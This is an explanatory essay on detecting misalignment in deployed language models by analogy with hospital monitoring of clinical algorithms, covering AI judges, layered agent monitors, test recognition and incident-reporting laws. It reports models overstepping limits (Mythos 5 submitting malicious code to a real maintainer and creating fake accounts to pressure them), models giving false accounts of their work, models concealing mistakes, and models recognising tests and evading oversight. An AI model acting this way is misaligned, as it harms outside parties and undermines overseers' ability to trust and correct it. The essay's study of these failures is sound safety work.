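Staff at a company with hundreds of millions of users cannot read every conversation, and most users would not want them to. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models for part of this work. The models search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood got worse, and assess whether something ChatGPT did could have been the reason. They then group the problems and summarise each group, so staff can study patterns instead of individual chats. The search covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

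The judges found faults that nobody had told them to look for. In one conversation, ChatGPT kept promising to finish work in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours. In another, it wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows when the user may have meant only certain cells. The judges also detected known differences between models from the text alone, such as GPT-5's tone being cooler than GPT-4o's.

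ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, in conversations where the user's mood worsened. This helps reviewers decide where to look, but searching only those conversations may miss most violations. Suppose moods worsen in 5% of conversations, and ChatGPT breaks the rules in 2% of those and 1% of the rest. In 10,000 conversations, 10 violations would be in the first group and 95 in the second, so even a perfect search of the first group would find fewer than one in ten. The search is also poorly suited to finding sycophancy, because flattery tends to improve a user's mood.

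Sheahan tested the judges against human experts' ratings of how serious each problem was. More capable judges found more of the real problems and raised fewer false alarms. But the test set contained a higher share of problems than real traffic does, so false alarms made up a smaller share of flags than they would in real use. For example, a judge might catch 80% of problems and wrongly flag 5% of sound conversations. Its flags would be correct 94% of the time if half the conversations contained a problem, but only 14% of the time if 1% did, as might be the case in ordinary use.

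### Reviewing what agents do

Agents can change files and contact other computers, so developers check their actions as well as their words. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring agents inside the company. The first layer is a set of *activation probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal calculations as it works. A second model then reviews the case, an investigative agent examines it further, and an automated investigation follows before people respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits samples of current internal traffic.

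An invented example shows why a developer would use several layers. Suppose 100 of 10 million sessions contain a problem, and each layer passes on 90% of the problem sessions it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

| After | Real problems still flagged | Harmless sessions still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 90 | 100,000 |
| Second layer | 81 | 1,000 |
| Third layer | 73 | 10 |

People then have 83 cases to read instead of 100,000, but the system misses 27 of the 100 real problems. The example also assumes that the layers' mistakes are unrelated. If the second layer flags harmless sessions for the same reasons as the first, it removes far fewer false alarms.

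Anthropic used a two-stage search of this kind on old records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in a search of about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, when staff assembling transcripts for METR came across a set the search had missed.

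Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known cases and no others as severe. Finding the known cases again is a reasonable but weak check, because there were only four and staff knew about them when they designed the search.

Many of these reviews depend on a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. That reasoning may be getting less useful for monitoring. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model through its chain of thought.

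### Releasing in stages and learning from failures

A developer can also limit the damage by giving a new model to a few people first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that a limited group of employees had used. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures.

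Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour before wider use by its staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. Long tasks are hard to test in a day. The institute concludes that control should rest mainly on staged deployment and live monitoring, though testing beforehand is still necessary.

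The small first stage of a rollout, like a small test set, will usually miss a rare fault. Even if the fault appears, somebody has to recognise it. OpenAI's trial of the flattering ChatGPT update contained plenty of flattery, but the company took the results as a sign that users approved.

Evaluations built from real traffic, including deployment simulation, use more realistic test questions and can be rerun on each new model. They are best at finding faults that resemble old ones, because the conversations come from people using an earlier model. Rollback shortens the last part of the detection lag, as it did for the ChatGPT update that made the model flatter users, but it does not detect faults.

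### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers also use monitoring as evidence that their models are safe enough to keep using. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low, partly because severe unknown misalignment is unlikely and partly because monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if it existed. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors internal use.

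Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of their training or the safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

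The second criticism matters more for monitoring. If the methods would lead to a finding of "low risk" whether the risk was low or high, the report's conclusion is weak evidence about the actual risk. The 80% sensitivity in the earlier hospital example had the same defect, because it stayed the same while the model became less useful.

Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of the report, without examining the models or the monitoring system. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that METR's conclusions did not change.

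### When a model recognises a test

The *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. In March 2026 OpenAI published a study of a wider habit it calls *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how someone might grade or monitor its work when the task mentions neither. For example, a model deciding whether to give a safety board a false copy of its survey answers might reason about whether a hidden check will compare the two versions.

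OpenAI examined o3 during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no alignment tests. Longer reasoning does not explain this rise in metagaming. In one scenario, about falsifying a log, metagaming increased steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant.

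In that scenario, further training between the end of that stage and release reduced metagaming from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded. In another scenario, an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

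In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026), which investigated the incident, reports that no real-world harm resulted.

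Mythos 5 had wrongly stated that the maintainer was part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident at AISI in a simulator with no internet connection to find out how much that belief mattered. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its work so far. The team edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

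After about four edits, most of Mythos 5's answers were that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the team added a section to the summary that explicitly ruled out an attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A test that relied on asking the model what it should do would therefore have made its behaviour look much better than it was.

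The team also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a tempting target outside the permitted scope.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to the forbidden target | Main reason given in runs where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
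| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model with the same inclinations might get past the obstacles. Opus 5.5's result is also uncertain, because the newer Anthropic models wrote that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore would not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on this point.

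A simple formula gives some idea of how much recognition would have to explain:

misconduct seen in the test = (1 − *r*) × *m*

Here *m* is how often the model misbehaves when it does not suspect a test, and *r* is the share of runs in which suspicion stops it from misbehaving. If *m* had stayed at 60% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, *r* would have to be 99.5% to bring the result down to 0.3%. Test recognition alone seems unlikely to have that large an effect, so part of the improvement is probably real. This is not proof, because a model can suspect a test without writing that it does.

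Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. GPT-6 Astra's output stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, and a model that treats its environment as fake may do things it would avoid elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues nonetheless advise testers to take such misconduct seriously. Mythos 5's output had also described its target as simulated, although the target was a real person.

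### What could serve as a label

A hospital can eventually establish whether a patient had sepsis, but language models do so many kinds of work that no single type of record can be used to check whether their outputs were correct.

| Use | Possible label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Tests the model has not seen, or whether the code still works weeks later | The developer seldom learns of later failures |
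| Factual questions | A trusted source | The source may be out of date |
| Personal advice | Whether the advice changes when the user leans the other way | Reveals bias without showing which advice is right |
| Agents acting on a computer | A log of their actions, compared with what the user authorised | Instructions rarely cover everything |
| Tone | Readers' ratings | Ratings can reward flattery |

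The Model Spec comes closest to a general label, because a judge can compare any answer with it. But OpenAI wrote its rules and may have left out something that matters to users. Sheahan notes that starting from the effect on users can reveal areas where the rules are less specific.

### Six hospital methods applied to language models

**Control charts** need no labels and carry over easily to anything a computer can count, such as words, refusals or flags from an automated reviewer. At a service that gives 100 million answers a week, a word used once in every 10,000 answers appears 10,000 times a week. If those uses are independent, the chart's upper limit is only 3% above the average, compared with about 18% for an average hospital's sepsis alerts.

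Such a sensitive chart would raise false alarms. A developer that charted 10,000 words would get about 27 alarms a week by chance, and Halloween would set off the alarm for "goblin". The chart of sepsis alerts also used eight ordinary weeks as its baseline, and a developer may change its model in that time. The old model is a better baseline. If the developer randomly assigns users to the old and new versions during a staged release, users of both versions see the same holidays and news.

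**Labelled samples** are harder to transfer. Detecting a fall in a sepsis model's sensitivity from 60% to 50% took about 190 true cases, or 2,700 records at Michigan's rate of sepsis. If a chatbot's fault occurs in one conversation in 10,000, finding 190 cases means checking about 1.9 million conversations. People cannot check that many, so the developer needs AI judges, and people to check a sample of the judges' decisions, including conversations the judges did not flag.

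Privacy also limits the sample. If only some users allow the developer to analyse their conversations, the results may not hold for the others, however many conversations it analyses. The hospital sample that no longer matched the hospital's patients had the same problem.

Researchers found the flaw in the care-management algorithm by comparing its predictions, which had looked accurate, with **a second, independent outcome**, illness. An independent check is harder to find for a language model, because a judge trained on the same kind of ratings as the chatbot may favour the same flattering answers. A model's own explanation is not independent of its behaviour either, so what it did, and to whom, is better evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They also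 note that in a similar incident, Anthropic's offline monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions seem justified.

**Subgroup checks** have already worked on a language model. OpenAI located the goblins by comparing personalities, and a developer can also compare products, languages, short and long conversations, or chat and agent tasks, without knowing anything about the user. Mythos 5 answered direct questions well but behaved badly on a long task, and an average over both could hide the bad behavior. Checks by race or state of health are harder, because chatbot developers usually have no reliable record of either and many users would object if they kept one. Someone also has to think of the right subgroups to compare, as with the chest drains.

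**Outside validation** is more limited when one company runs the model for everyone. Michigan's researchers could test Epic's sepsis model without Epic's help because their hospital had both the model's scores and the patients' records. Outsiders can question a chatbot, as the auditors of GPT-4o and GPT-5 did, but they need access from the developer to see how the chatbot responds to other users or how well the developer monitors it.

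That access has grown. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). This access is much closer to what Michigan had, although Anthropic still decides who gets it.

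**Frontline complaints** revealed the surge in sepsis alerts and the ChatGPT update that made the model flatter users. They are less reliable for detecting subtle faults. A nurse sees the same model's alerts for many patients and can notice a pattern, while most chatbot users see only their own conversations. The affected users apparently could not perceive some of the problems that OpenAI's judges found.

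Employees who use a model all day are closer to the nurse's position. OpenAI now lets any employee report suspected misalignment for review and appeal to senior leadership if the report is overruled (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The testers who thought the ChatGPT update seemed slightly off could have used this process to raise their doubts formally, though OpenAI might still have launched the update.

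### How far the comparison holds

The best argument for borrowing hospital methods is that the faults are similar in structure. Epic's model predicted recognised sepsis and ChatGPT earned approval, and routine measurements could not distinguish either behaviour from the intended goal. The most informative tests are similar too. Kamran and colleagues removed evidence of doctors' actions from the data to see whether the sepsis model's accuracy fell. AISI added facts to Mythos 5's summary to see whether its attacks stopped.

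Developers have some advantages over hospitals. A small hospital may wait years for enough cases of sepsis, while a popular chatbot produces more data in a day than its developer can review. The developer can also replay a task many times with one detail changed, and can replace the model for every user at once. But because users share one model, a fault also reaches all of them at once, and unless the developer withholds the update from some users, there is no comparison group.

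The hospital analogy is weaker for agents because they can do harm faster. A sepsis alert has no effect until a nurse or doctor responds, so checking a chart weekly may be enough, but an agent can delete files or contact strangers within minutes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore combines monitoring with safeguards that block actions and with *sandboxes*, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. Hospital monitoring has no close equivalent to these safeguards because it relies on staff to decide whether to act on the model's output.

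A more basic objection is that hospital methods depend on checks leaving a model's behaviour unchanged. The Epic model calculated the same score whether or not anyone was studying it, which is why a silent trial works. A model that reasons about oversight may behave differently when it expects a check. A hospital that finds errors can also fix them by adding corrected cases to the training data, but a developer that trains directly against what its monitor flags risks teaching the model to avoid being flagged without fixing the problem.

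At present this objection applies more strongly to tests than to ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies in a sample of public traffic. In the confirmed cases, no model showed awareness that it was in real use. These figures are likely too low, because they predate GPT-6 Astra and include only what models wrote down. Still, they suggest records of ordinary use are less distorted than test results. For faults such as flattery or goblins, there is little reason to think models behave differently when watched.

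### Duties to report incidents

Developers have to report some failures to governments, but the laws concern serious harm more than wrong goals.

| Place | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (AI Act, Article 55) | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025 |
| California (SB 53) | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
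| New York (RAISE Act) | The state | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The EU duty covers general-purpose models that the law classes as posing systemic risk. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, to lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. A death could count as a serious incident if someone established that it was connected to a chatbot's flattery.

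California's definition is narrower. It covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, and harm from catastrophic risks, which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to requiring a report of a wrong goal. Mythos 5's attack during the AISI test would probably not qualify, since nobody was hurt and the model deceived a stranger instead of Anthropic.

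OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, including models that concealed mistakes and uploaded files to public websites. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, can take longer. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company acted voluntarily because the industry had no common framework with explicit standards for disclosure.

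None of these deadlines makes a developer find a fault sooner. California's 15 days, for example, start at discovery. Anthropic discovered its January 2026 break-in seven months later, so under such a rule the 15 days would have started only then.
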